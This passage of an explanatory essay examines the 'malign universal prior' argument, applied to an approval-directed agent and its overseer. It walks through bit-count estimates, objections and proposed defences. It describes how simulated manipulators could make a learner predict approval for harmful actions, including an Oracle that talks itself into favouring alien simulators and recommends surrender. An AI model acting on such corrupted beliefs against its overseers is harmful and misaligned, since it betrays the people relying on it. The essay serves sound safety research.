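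Simulated inhabitants also need no separate code for their good predictions and their eventual false one, because both follow from what they want. Christiano expected a fraction of civilisations to give accurate predictions forever, but thought that most would have some agenda and would at some point give up part of their weight to advance it.

This reply removes one reason to think that a mimic must be longer, but it doesn't show that the mimic is shorter. A program that simulates another universe still needs code to specify that universe, and nothing so far offsets the added length.

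### The anthropic update

The proposed offset is the anthropic update, the predictive accuracy a hypothesis gains by assuming that somebody is using its output for an important decision. Jessica Taylor explains in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that agents inside a hypothesis can take into account that the record is going into a learner with a particular prior, but Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own.

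As a toy example, suppose the possible worlds that the inhabitants know about could produce a trillion different records, all equally likely. A program that treats them alike gives each a probability of about 2^(−40). But the inhabitants have no reason to predict a record that nobody uses. If one record in a million guides an important decision, they can ignore the others and give each of these million records a probability of about 2^(−20). If Hugh's record is among them, the inhabitants' program gains 20 bits over the first program, which multiplies its weight by about a million.

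Xu notes that no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible distributions, so greater accuracy in some worlds means lower accuracy in others. The inhabitants predict badly in worlds where being right would gain them nothing.

The inhabitants can also choose between learners. Description length depends on the programming language, so they would concentrate on learners whose language gives their own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, a gain of 20 to 30 bits, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, a gain of about ten more. He says he isn't sure of the first range, and he offers no measurements for either guess.

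A faithful model could in principle include the same assumption about how people will use its output. But to limit itself to the relevant records, its code would have to define the learner's prior and what counts as an important decision. Christiano expected these definitions to take more bits than specifying a simple universe whose inhabitants work them out themselves, but his critics dispute this.

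### Does the gain cover the cost?

The argument comes down to a subtraction. Let the best faithful account of the world give Hugh's record a weight of w. Suppose the inhabitants use an equally good account, but keep only the fraction f of its weight that falls on records used for important decisions, and scale that fraction up to fill the whole. They then give Hugh's record w/f. If the program that contains them costs c bits, its total weight on the record is 2^(−c) × w/f. Dividing by w gives the odds of mimic to faithful model, and in bits the mimic's lead is:

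lead = log₂(1/f) − c

Here c includes the laws of the inhabitants' universe, the reading rule, and the chance that they try this at all. With c = 25 and f = 2^(−35), for example, the mimic has the ten-bit lead assumed earlier. The formula is idealised because it assumes that the inhabitants can predict Hugh as well as the best faithful model does.

Christiano thought c could be very small. He expected that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could probably produce worlds that could support life. He thought it plausible that, among programs that do anything interesting, those with suitable inhabitants start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. That makes c at most 20 to 30 bits. Subtracting this from the gain of 30 to 40 bits from Xu's guesses about language and importance leaves the mimic ahead by 0 to 20 bits.

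Xu also estimated the cost of a universe directly, using the Game of Life as a stand-in:

| Item | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life, in a favourable language | 6 bytes (up to 96 in others) | 48 |
| An 8-by-8 starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 |
| A rule for reading the output | 2 bytes | 16 |
| The whole universe of agents | About 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 | 128, with a range of 80 to 8,000 |
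| Information in the data about how someone is using the prior | At least a million bytes | 8 million |

The sizes of the rules come from people who compete to write the shortest programs. The size of the starting pattern is much more speculative. Xu knew of a ten-cell pattern in the Game of Life that grows forever, but nobody has shown a pattern that produces intelligence.

The million bytes in the last row is a guess at how much information distinguishes this decision from everything else a program could produce. Many programs simulate no universe, many universes contain no observers, and few observers ever use the universal prior, let alone in this language and for something important. Data containing that much information rule out nearly every short program. On Xu's figures, the surviving programs are at least a million bytes long, and specifying a universe of agents takes no more than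 a thousand of those bytes. The remaining bytes can specify details that make the inhabitants care about this particular decision. Xu acknowledged some "cart-horse issues" with the estimate.

Which program is shorter depends on which of these guesses is right. A gain of 30 to 40 bits would not offset the 128 bits of a 16-byte universe, and the faithful model would be shorter by roughly 90 bits. But those 30 to 40 bits count only the choice of language and the importance of the decision. If the inhabitants can also assume everything in the last row, log₂(1/f) rises to about eight million, a thousand times the length in bits of even a 1,000-byte universe. The mimic would then be so much shorter that no realistic number of disapprovals could make up the difference. The argument gives a reason why the mimic could be shorter, but the guesses are too rough to establish that it is.

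### From predicting people to predicting approval

This reasoning is about predicting people, or data in general, and a model of Hugh's ratings is one case. Xu's example is a person typing text, Christiano's is a camera recording a scene, and Taylor's is a person in a sealed room.

Taylor's example is particularly close to the reflective rating that Christiano wanted Arthur to use. People give a learner some sensor data and ask it what a person will say after thinking for a year in the sealed room. They act on the prediction immediately and enter the person's real answer when the year is over. People could therefore base a year of decisions on a false prediction before the mimic lost any weight. The wait is shorter for Hugh's ten-hour rating, but in most cases nobody ever obtains that rating.

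Corrupting Arthur's predictions also gives the aliens direct influence over Arthur's actions, because Arthur automatically takes the action with the highest predicted approval. A false weather forecast, by contrast, matters only if someone relies on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, another common design, a system infers a teacher's values by watching what the teacher does. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that aliens who can corrupt the system's predictions about the teacher can also corrupt the values it infers. With Arthur, they don't need that extra step, because the predicted approval is already the score used to choose actions.

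However, the approval data alone may be too small for the argument to apply. Ten thousand yes-or-no ratings contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, far less than the million bytes in Xu's estimate. A program could fit them by listing them, or with a few crude rules, without simulating anybody. But in the version of Arthur that learns from examples, the model also has to predict Arthur's own observations. These might include years of video and text, and could contain the information about Arthur's situation that the anthropic update relies on.

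Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* about AI systems whose preferences refer to their programmers. Such a system might identify the people who cause the keystrokes it receives, model them, and try to do what they really want. Its behaviour then depends on who it believes those people are. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of the system that, from the system's point of view, the simulation was the most probable cause of the keystrokes. The superintelligence could then choose what the supposed programmers wanted.

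Arthur would think that the Hugh at the other end of the terminal was most probably simulated. He might understand human judgement very well and still predict approval for a harmful action, because he expects the simulator to decide what this Hugh types.

The superintelligence never has to contact Arthur. Yudkowsky notes that the immediate harm comes from the local system's own model of distant superintelligences. This works if the system believes that they follow a logical decision theory, on which an agent chooses as though it were also determining what any accurate model of it would choose. Such an agent may create the copies because doing so makes systems like Arthur expect them. The simulations might use few of its resources, and in return it could gain control of everything our civilisation would otherwise influence. It would do even better if Arthur expected the copies without its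 having to make them.

Yudkowsky expected the attack to work by default against a system that reasons about what causes its observations, believes that such distant superintelligences care about what happens here, and has preferences that a false belief about its surroundings can redirect. An approval-directed agent has the third weakness by design, because its choices depend on what it believes Hugh would say. It may also have the other two, depending on how much its approval model reasons about the world beyond Hugh.

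### The argument without the universal prior

In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument. She asks the reader to imagine waking with no memories, surrounded by wizards who say they have summoned a godlike being to save their world. The being soon understands the wizards' world, but nothing in that world's laws explains why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid in some village. A simulator interested in the summoned one's decisions would explain this very well. The being therefore concludes that it is in a simulation and tries to serve the simulators. Kosoy thinks the argument threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can estimate what other civilisations would want.

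Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior, using an example about predicting approval. In the example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that always honestly tries to predict what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. People are deciding whether to go to war or give in, and for each option they ask the Oracle how likely it is that humanity's President will approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis.

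By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be glad. But the Oracle also considers where its observations come from. Simulating only an Oracle and what it sees takes little compute, and a simulator would most want to influence important decisions. For each real Oracle facing such a decision, there could be millions of simulated ones, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

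The Oracle then estimates what the simulators want. In Matolcsi's story, human values are unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. In their simulations, the President later disapproves if the Oracle recommends war and approves if it recommends giving in. The real Oracle can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it predicts that the President will approve of giving in.

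Some invented numbers show how few simulations this takes. Suppose that a real President would approve of the war with a probability of 0.9 and of giving in with a probability of 0.2, while the simulators arrange for approval to be certain after giving in and impossible after war. If a share s of Oracles in this position are simulated, the honest predictions are:

approval after war = 0.9 × (1 − s)

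approval after giving in = 0.2 × (1 − s) + s

The two are equal when s is about 0.41, which means seven simulated Oracles for every ten real ones. With a million simulations for each real case, the predicted approval of war is less than one in a million.

Here the mimic is the hypothesis that simulators are producing the Oracle's observations. It fits the whole record because the simulators deliberately reproduce what a real Oracle would see, but it differs from the real President on the decision they want to influence. The Oracle adopts this hypothesis through explicit reasoning, whereas Xu's learner would select a mimic merely because it was a short program that fitted the data.

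The people who asked the question don't have to share the Oracle's conclusion. In the story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it believes the simulation contains only the one sentence of his that it has heard. Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was asking only for a probability, because a decision has far greater consequences in the real world than in a small simulation.

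The universal prior matters again if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the Oracle can't compare their numbers and needs another way to weight them. One option is to give more weight to those that a shorter program can locate. Xu's argument then applies again, because the simulators may need only one simulation, rather than millions, if they run it at an easily described place in a universe with simple laws.

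Matolcsi considered the two arguments otherwise the same, and thought that talk of the Solomonoff prior had mostly distracted people from the main point. He also thought this probably wouldn't matter in practice, at least in the intermediate term, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

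## Does the argument survive its objections?

Most of the debate over this argument has taken place on the web forum LessWrong. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page that Demski last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts dated from June 2018 to April 2025. The participants disagree mainly about how long a mimic would have to be and whether the inhabitants of a simulated universe could learn enough about Hugh to copy him.

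### Does planning a false rating make a program longer?

The simulated inhabitants plan the false rating themselves, which answers the natural objection that a mimic is a faithful model with an extra line of code. The program still needs a smaller addition to single out a civilisation that wouldn't predict honestly forever, since some would. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, estimated this addition at 1 to 12 bits, with five as his best guess. He thought that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their universe's output would do so to survive, believing that a wrong prediction would end the simulation. Five bits is less than the 6.6 bits that a mimic loses when Hugh disapproves of an action it had confidently recommended.

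A related objection is that manipulators seem to have no room to depart from the truth, because in the long run no computable program predicts better than the universal prior. A reviewer of Xu's essay raised this objection but also found a gap in it. This accuracy guarantee covers only worlds that a computer could simulate exactly, and the universal prior isn't computable. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a world that contains a learner using this prior and that changes in response to the learner's predictions. Arthur's world is like this, because his predictions determine what he does. The reviewer concluded that the danger depends on how people use the learner as well as on its prior.

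### Would rival manipulators cancel out?

If many civilisations want different things, their false ratings might cancel out. Suppose manipulators hold 90% of the weight and a faithful model holds the other 10%. The faithful model gives approval a probability of 0.9 for a safe action and 0.1 for a harmful one. Half of the manipulators, by weight, rate the harmful action 1 and the safe one 0, and the other half do the opposite. The learner then predicts 0.54 for the safe action and 0.46 for the harmful one, so Arthur still chooses the safe one. But if manipulators with 50% of the weight favour the harmful action and those with 40% favour the safe one, the predictions become 0.49 for the safe action and 0.51 for the harmful one, so Arthur chooses the harmful one. The less weight the faithful model has, the more evenly the manipulators must be split for Arthur to choose the safe action.

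Christiano didn't expect a balance, because he thought that civilisations would reach agreements early in their history to avoid wasting resources on competition, and would use their joint influence to promote compromise values. They couldn't communicate, so each would have to work out what the others would accept. He described his confidence in this kind of cooperation as a minority view. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, doubts that cooperation would be easy, because civilisations in computable universes may be unable to reason accurately about one another. But he adds that even without an agreement, their values might be similar enough to push predictions in the same direction.

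Competition might also make manipulation not worth attempting. Christiano replied that if few civilisations tried, each could gain a lot of influence, so more would join in. By the time the rewards were too small to attract anyone else, manipulators would already hold most of the weight. Competition could therefore limit how far they push Arthur in any one direction, but it doesn't restore the faithful model's weight.

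### Can the inhabitants find the output channel?

In 2021, Cohen argued that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't discover the rule that turns events there into predictions. They can work out their physical laws, but they can't tell from those laws which events produce output.

In his example, a Turing machine has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. It reads a 0 or a 1 from each tape, so there are 80 possible combinations of state and symbols. For each combination, the machine might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, which makes 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The inhabitants might discover that the seventh state organises their whole world, but they couldn't infer from this whether it writes any output. However intelligent they are, they can't guess better than the true distribution of output rules allows.

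Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would act on such guesses. If one option certainly yields 0.9 and another yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, a sensible agent doesn't flip a coin and then act as though the risky option will yield 1. In Christiano's account, the inhabitants guess an output rule and act on it, and they might pursue the project with a probability of only 1%, a penalty of about seven bits. Cohen argued that steps like these replace the agents' judgement with chance, so a program that specified all of them would benefit little from containing intelligent agents.

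Christiano agreed that the inhabitants can't know the rule, but argued that their message only has to be easier to read than an ordinary camera or computer record. If the universe ran on the Game of Life, a record on a hard drive would be a complicated pattern of cells moving through space, and a program would need a lot of additional code to read it. The inhabitants could make their message readable with less code by writing it in clumps of matter the size of stars, encoding it in the most energetic events in the universe, or making a quadrillion copies. They could also ignore output rules that nobody could influence and prepare for many of the others at once. Christiano saw randomising as just one of their strategies, which they would use only if it gave them more influence than the alternatives. He acknowledged that the camera is easier to find because it comes earlier in history, in a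 world with less going on, but he thought this advantage was tiny.

Cohen proposed another competitor for the mimic. A short program could take the universal prior and keep only records that people use for important decisions. It would get the benefit of the anthropic update without simulating anyone who might later give a false rating. He offered these rough estimates:

| What the program has to specify | Best guess, in bits | Range, in bits |
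|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun when they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about an output channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to output records used for important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Mimic in total, on the original guesses** | **96** | |
| **Program that selects important records directly** | **30** | **18–100** |

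On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so the mimic has almost no weight by comparison. Christiano objected to the first three rows, arguing that a program could instead search many worlds for whatever pattern agents can most easily create. He thought that for any search that finds important decisions, there is a simpler one that finds a pattern agents can control. Cohen's 15 bits plus 5 bits also imply that only one civilisation in a million has the necessary motives, which Christiano found surprising but not indefensible.

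Cohen accepted that searching for deliberate signals would save a lot of code. He tentatively thought the two searches differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits, whereas Christiano thought the search for signals was far simpler. They didn't resolve this. If Cohen is right, two or three disapprovals from Hugh would offset any advantage the mimic has, but that advantage could be far too large to offset this way if Christiano is right. Cohen's point about guessing is sound, but it doesn't determine which search takes less code, and neither of them had a way to measure that.

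### What if many people use the prior?

Charlie Steiner expected the argument to fail because there seemed to be too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. In 2022, he compared rough lengths for honest and manipulative programs and changed his mind, putting his confidence in the result at about 85%. He used these figures:

| Item | Steiner's rough figure |
|---|---|
| What a person senses in 80 years, at 10 million bits a second | 10^16 bits |
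| The state of every electron on Earth | 10^51 bits |
| The laws and starting state of our universe | A few hundred bits |
| The design of a simple computer | Under a few thousand bits |
| The working part of human DNA | 10^8 bits |

On these figures, simulating the universe takes far less code than describing the Earth, as Xu had also suggested. But the program must also contain the observer's design and a code that picks out this observer from others with the same design. Steiner thought this code was probably the longest part. The observer's memories add no length to the program, because they come with the observer.

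The manipulators' program also has to pick out an observer, but only from those who use the universal prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a universe contains 2^60 similar observers, so an honest program needs 60 bits to pick out one. If only one of them ever uses the prior, the manipulators' program needs no bits for this step and is much shorter overall, even though it must also specify the manipulators' own universe. If all 2^60 use it, both programs need 60 bits for this step, and the honest program is shorter because it doesn't have to specify a second universe.

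Steiner concluded that honest physical hypotheses compete successfully when the prior is commonly used, and lose when it is rarely used. By this reasoning, an approval model that handles routine backups in every office is less vulnerable than the first one to make a decision of historic importance. But common use doesn't protect an unusual decision if the manipulators can single it out with a short description. Steiner's example is the first person in a universe to find a device that computes the universal prior and use it for a crucial choice.

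A commenter doubted that a universe with enough computing power to simulate others could have such a short description. Steiner answered that a short program can run every possible program by giving each a few steps at a time, so enormous computations don't require long descriptions. But he regarded the problem as a curiosity for AI safety, since nobody has a device that computes the universal prior.

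### Can anyone simulate a person who uses an uncomputable prior?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in 2024 that the prior's uncomputability is also a problem for the manipulators. No program can simulate a person who consults the universal prior, so the manipulators can't find Hugh's decision by simulating worlds until they reach him.

The inhabitants of a simulated universe could simulate people who use a computable approximation of the universal prior. But anyone who designs an approximation for practical use will want quick answers, so it will give little weight to a program that simulates an entire universe before making a prediction. The inhabitants could therefore influence the universal prior, whose users they couldn't simulate, but not the practical methods.

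Even if the approximation included the inhabitants' own universe, simulating Hugh would mean simulating his learner, which would simulate the inhabitants, who would be simulating Hugh. Each layer also has to compute galaxies irrelevant to the decision, so it runs more slowly than the layer outside it. By the time the inhabitants see the simulated learner read their output, they have already produced that output and can't change it.

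A commenter replied that people often influence a process they couldn't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence officials look for and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Chess programs face a similar regress, because each player has to consider what the other is thinking. Some programs limit it by assuming that both sides move at random beyond a certain depth, which works quite well.

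Steiner had suggested a more literal approach, in which the inhabitants simulate a world until somebody is about to consult the prior, then copy the record so far. They can't compute the prior's answer, but they can simulate what would follow from each possible answer. This takes one extra bit for each bit of the answer. An honest program can't compute the answer either, so it needs the same number of extra bits.

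nostalgebraist doubted that approximation errors would stay small. When air flows over a wing, a thin layer near the surface behaves differently from the rest, and a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong. Approximating the prior at every level of the regress might similarly change the result completely. Even if the regress settles into a stable pattern, the pattern may carry no message. The only stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random, so knowing it doesn't help anyone predict the next move. But if only two of 2^100 possible actions are stable, knowing which two they are provides 99 bits of information.

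This objection exposes a gap in the argument as Christiano and Xu stated it, because they don't explain how anybody came to use an uncomputable prior. One commenter thought the hypothetical was confused. The example of the experts shows that manipulation doesn't always require an exact simulation, but it doesn't show how much the inhabitants could learn about a particular learner by reasoning alone. The objection is weaker against Matolcsi's version, which doesn't depend on the universal prior.

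### A prior with no place for the predictor

Wyeth originally doubted that the manipulation counts as an attack. He had assumed that the universal prior leads to reasonable beliefs. On that assumption, if the prior gives a high probability to a simulation whose operators are about to interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too, and the learner isn't making a mistake. He partly changed his mind after talking to several researchers, including Demski, Kosoy and Sam Eisenstat.

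Wyeth came to think that the universal prior has a flaw manipulators might be able to exploit, because it gives no extra weight to worlds in which a computer is making the predictions. Under this prior, the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. People take it for granted that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it, but under the universal prior a hypothesis gains weight by explaining that fact. "Somebody chose to simulate this predictor" is such an explanation.

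He calls the universe where people use the prior Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. He also quotes a reply to his earlier scepticism from Wei Dai, who compares the lengths of two programs. Dai assumes that both universes follow the same laws, P, from different starting conditions. Adversaria builds a trillion full-scale replicas of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If K stands for the length of the shortest description and the vertical bar means "given", then:

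real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(location of the planet | …)

replica: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(location of the replica | …)

The second line omits Adversaria's technology and plans because they develop from its starting conditions. Dai therefore gives each replica about as much weight as the real planet, so a trillion replicas outweigh it by about 40 bits. He also assumes that civilisations like Predictoria's fairly often become like Adversaria's. If only one in a million did, the replicas would still outweigh the real planet by a million to one.

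More observations wouldn't necessarily help Predictoria. Adversaria can stop a replica some time after interfering with it and use the freed resources to build another that matches everything Predictoria has seen so far.

The comparison depends on how much code it takes to specify a location. In a reply to a commenter, Wyeth denied that running a trillion simulations gives a civilisation a trillion times the weight it would get from running one. If a program has to pick one simulation from a numbered list of a trillion, the number takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. Dai's ratio holds only if finding each replica takes no more code than finding the real planet.

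Wyeth also argues that a program has to specify when Adversaria will intervene. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 1,024 can have one under ten bits long. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But this could take many years, and Predictoria might suspect it is in one again around important decisions.

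The remaining comparison is mostly between the length of the laws of Adversaria and the length of a description of where the predictor is in Predictoria. Wyeth couldn't tell which would be longer, but he thought the description of the predictor's location couldn't be much longer than the laws. Laws that readily produce intelligent life also provide a short description of intelligence, which an honest program could use to find the predictor.

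His remaining doubts concern how much has to go right:

| Requirement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Adversaria has simple laws | Otherwise it begins with little weight |
| Intelligent life evolves there without special instructions | A program that had to define intelligence could use the definition to find the predictor directly |
| This happens fairly early | Specifying a very late moment may take too many bits |
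| Its inhabitants care greatly about universes they can never reach | Otherwise they have no reason to run the simulations; Wyeth suspects that caring about them is a philosophical mistake |
| They have a great deal of usable computing power | They need it for the simulations |
| They may have to coordinate with rival simulators | Rivals may be hard to predict |
| Predictoria is computable, and preferably simple | Otherwise Adversaria needs many more simulations to include it |
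| People in Predictoria can reason about Adversaria | Otherwise they can't anticipate what it wants |

The timing requirement could take many bits to specify. A typical step number around 10^100 takes about 332 bits to write, but a round number near it would take far fewer.

Wyeth concluded that the argument's logic isn't obviously flawed, but guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Even if Adversaria meets every requirement, he expects it to have no drastic advantage at the start and to lose weight over time. He compares the argument to one for God's existence, which holds that it would be surprising to find oneself a thinking being and not a rock unless a thinking creator had taken a personal interest. His list of requirements makes the mimic less likely but doesn't rule it out, because he doesn't assign a number of bits to any of them.

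Two commenters on Wyeth's post raised further objections. One pointed out that a learner can restrict itself to programs below a fixed length and running time and still have a limit on its total error. The other replied that a mimic can stay within this limit, just as it can within Solomonoff's, and offered about $400 for a convincing explanation of why error limits would exclude mimics.

The other objection was that a sufficiently sophisticated agent would refuse to cooperate with simulators, so they would have no reason to simulate it. The reply was that an agent needs beliefs to make choices, and a mimic's predictions feel like any other belief. This reply is especially strong for Arthur, who would have to recognize a prediction as manipulation before he could refuse to act on it.

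### Building in what the manipulators know

If manipulators benefit from knowing that somebody will use the predictions, a designer could give the learner the same knowledge. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers a learner that treats itself as part of the world and includes the anthropic update from the start. The manipulators would then lose their advantage in predictive accuracy.

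But whoever runs the simulations could respond by building many such learners. They would guess the record that Hugh's learner was given, feed it to their own learners, and follow it with ratings of their choice. Suppose they build 99 learners for every one belonging to someone like Hugh. A learner given this record then has a 99% chance of being one of theirs, so it should predict the ratings they chose. The simulations succeed in this case because the learner's inference about where it might be is correct.

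The designer might try to exclude simulations because they aren't real. Taylor replies that manipulators could use real planets instead. Some of the universe's many galaxies could hold "zoos", planets that resemble those where life evolves naturally. On a zoo planet, hidden nanobots would influence what the person in Taylor's sealed room says at the end of the year. The room, the person and the answer would all be physically real, so a rule against simulations wouldn't exclude them.

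A natural Earth usually has more influence over the rest of the universe than a zoo does. The designer could therefore weight learners by the importance of the decisions that depend on them. With 99 zoos for every natural Earth, each natural Earth would need more than 99 times a zoo's weight for a learner to be more likely on a natural Earth than in a zoo.

But to measure importance, the designer has to decide which parts of the universe matter before the learner knows what the universe is like. If the measure overvalues a useless region of space, manipulators can give their zoos access to that region and gain weight easily. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and so was Christiano when they discussed it.

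Kosoy commented that a designer needn't write the measure by hand. An agent that has the right values and chooses actions by their consequences will already act as though it is on the natural Earth, if its choices matter far more there. But this moves the problem from the measure to the values, because manipulators may also be able to corrupt the values that an agent learns by observing a person.

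### Making the honest hypothesis cheaper

Kosoy also suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with very little added length. A faithful hypothesis could then locate Arthur with an instruction such as "find where this code exists", instead of a long description of one computer. The designer might also supply models of physics, or even bridge rules, and count them as shorter than they are. Suppose that locating Arthur takes 200 bits without his code and 20 with it, and that the mimic gains nothing from the change. A mimic that was 100 bits ahead would then be 80 bits behind. Kosoy aimed only to give the correct hypothesis a weight comparable to the mimic's, so that a cautious learner could handle cases where the two disagree.

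In a later exchange with Christiano, she proposed giving every hypothesis a generous budget for locating the observer. It would work as follows:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This represents the laws of physics, so it can be short even if it takes a long time to run.
2. Choose a number n with a probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is close to zero. Very large numbers are then fairly common.
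3. Build a random finite automaton with n states. An automaton is a simple machine that remembers only which state it is in. This one represents the bridge rules, which can be long but have to be easy to run.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton to get the predictions.

A faithful hypothesis can now use complicated bridge rules without losing much weight, so the mimic gains little from simpler ones. Christiano worried that a short program could run every possible computation and leave the automaton to select any one of them with almost no loss of weight. Kosoy replied that an automaton needs about n states with exactly the right connections to select a particular n-bit program. If a typical automaton has m states, the chance of this is about m^(−n). For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is 10^(−300), whereas the universal prior gives the program itself a weight of about 10^(−30).

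Christiano remained uneasy because bridge rules are only one possible flaw in a prior. A manipulator could exploit any other, such as the choice of programming language. He thought there was a significant probability that a mimic would get at least 2^100 times the weight of the true hypothesis. Kosoy expected many flaws to be harmless, because if a prior unfairly favours one kind of universe, the manipulators it favours will come from such universes, tend to share the bias, and aim at universes like their own. Christiano preferred to make the learner as perceptive as the manipulators. If they can work out that a certain class of decisions matters more, the learner should do the same and adjust its beliefs.

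### Describing the world from outside

Kosoy's most ambitious proposal changes what a hypothesis describes. In most theories of ideal agents, a hypothesis predicts what one particular agent will observe. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, call such agents Cartesian, because the theory draws a sharp line between the agent and the world. They argue that Cartesian agents form strange beliefs even without manipulators. Suppose somebody throws a towel over Arthur's camera. "The laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics stay the same", so a Cartesian Arthur has to take it seriously. A physicist would find the idea absurd, because physicists see nothing special about one camera.

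In their alternative, a hypothesis describes the whole universe without singling out any observer. The agent knows its own source code, so it looks for where that code is running in the universe and checks what inputs the code receives there. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should observe those inputs. This serves the same purpose as the bridge rules without adding a long description of the agent's sensors to each hypothesis.

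It is hard to define what it means for a universe to run a program. The sum 2 + 2 has the same answer in every universe, so any universe would seem to be calculating it. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the agent be uncertain about what programs output. Roughly, a computation counts as running if the physical facts determine its result. The agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across the set. With this "infra-Bayesian" approach, the agent doesn't need an exact description of a universe larger than itself.

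In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy explains how this might protect against mimics. If simpler bridge rules shorten a mimic's description by a hundred bits, its odds improve by a factor of 2^100, and a Cartesian AI becomes practically certain that it is in a simulation. The people around it have the same evidence but shouldn't reach that conclusion, because nobody has a comparable reason to simulate them. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree, since none of them would treat its own point of view as special. If Hugh and Arthur both reasoned this way, Arthur could not become convinced that simulators were entering the ratings while Hugh had good reason to think otherwise.

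Neither Kosoy nor Appel has proved this. When they introduced the theory, they had worked out its basic mathematical properties but hadn't shown that it improves an agent's ability to learn. Kosoy told Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism for themselves, which would reduce the problem. Elsewhere, she warned that this could make matters worse, because the physicalist reasoning would take place inside a hypothesis that was itself an agent with its own aims.

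The theory also restricts what an agent can value. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make a universe worse. Kosoy describes an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having either one alone, and having neither must be the worst outcome. The agent therefore can't consider the red room so unpleasant that it would be better never to see it. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing can be worse than death, although people can easily imagine worse fates. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

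## Does the worry apply to trained neural networks?

The learner in the argument so far has unlimited time and considers every possible program. Real approval models are neural networks of limited size. Developers train them by adjusting numerical parameters, and each prediction has to finish quickly. A mimic that would dominate the ideal learner might be too slow to run in such a network, or training might never find it.

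### What a penalty on running time does

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, noted that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In a common simplified form, a program's cost in bits is:

cost = length + log₂(running time)

Doubling a program's running time therefore adds the same penalty as one more bit of code. Suppose a faithful model of Hugh takes 10^15 steps and a mimic that simulates another universe takes 10^100. The penalty for running time is about 50 bits for the model and 332 bits for the mimic. Even if the mimic's code were ten bits shorter, its total penalty would be about 272 bits larger.

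This wouldn't be enough if the mimic's lead were in the millions of bits, as Xu's largest estimate implies. A much harsher penalty, such as one bit per step, would exclude simulated universes but also most useful models of a person.

Taylor doubted that a speed prior would work even against a smaller lead. She argues in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that a hypothesis can estimate the probability that Earth is in an alien zoo without simulating the universe around it. She suggests it could use something like a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. If this took 10^18 steps, compared with 10^15 for the faithful model, the speed prior would penalize the mimic by only ten more bits, just enough to cancel its ten-bit lead.

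A commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens want without simulating them. Matolcsi's Oracle suggests a partial answer, since it guesses the simulators' wishes from the values it expects most civilisations to have. Even a rough guess could change a close decision.

But the speed prior still makes the mimic harder to write. In Xu's version, the program contains only simple laws and a starting pattern, and intelligence develops over an immense running time. A speed prior penalizes that long running time, so a fast mimic needs code that can reason from the start. Nobody knows how long this code would have to be.

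### Can the smallest circuit contain a mimic?

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano considered a learner that selects only for computational efficiency. He used Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Each gate runs once, so the number of gates measures how much computation a circuit does. He asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to a given accuracy could be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because this happens to serve its own goals. In a model of Hugh's ratings, a daemon would be a mimic.

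He suspected that the smallest circuit that fits the record couldn't be a daemon. A daemon uses gates to decide whether to predict well, and it decides to do so in every recorded case. A circuit without those gates would be smaller and could never choose to predict badly. Suppose a mimic uses a million gates to predict Hugh and 50,000 to decide whether to output the prediction. Without those 50,000 gates, it would give the same ratings on the recorded cases, so the mimic wasn't the smallest circuit.

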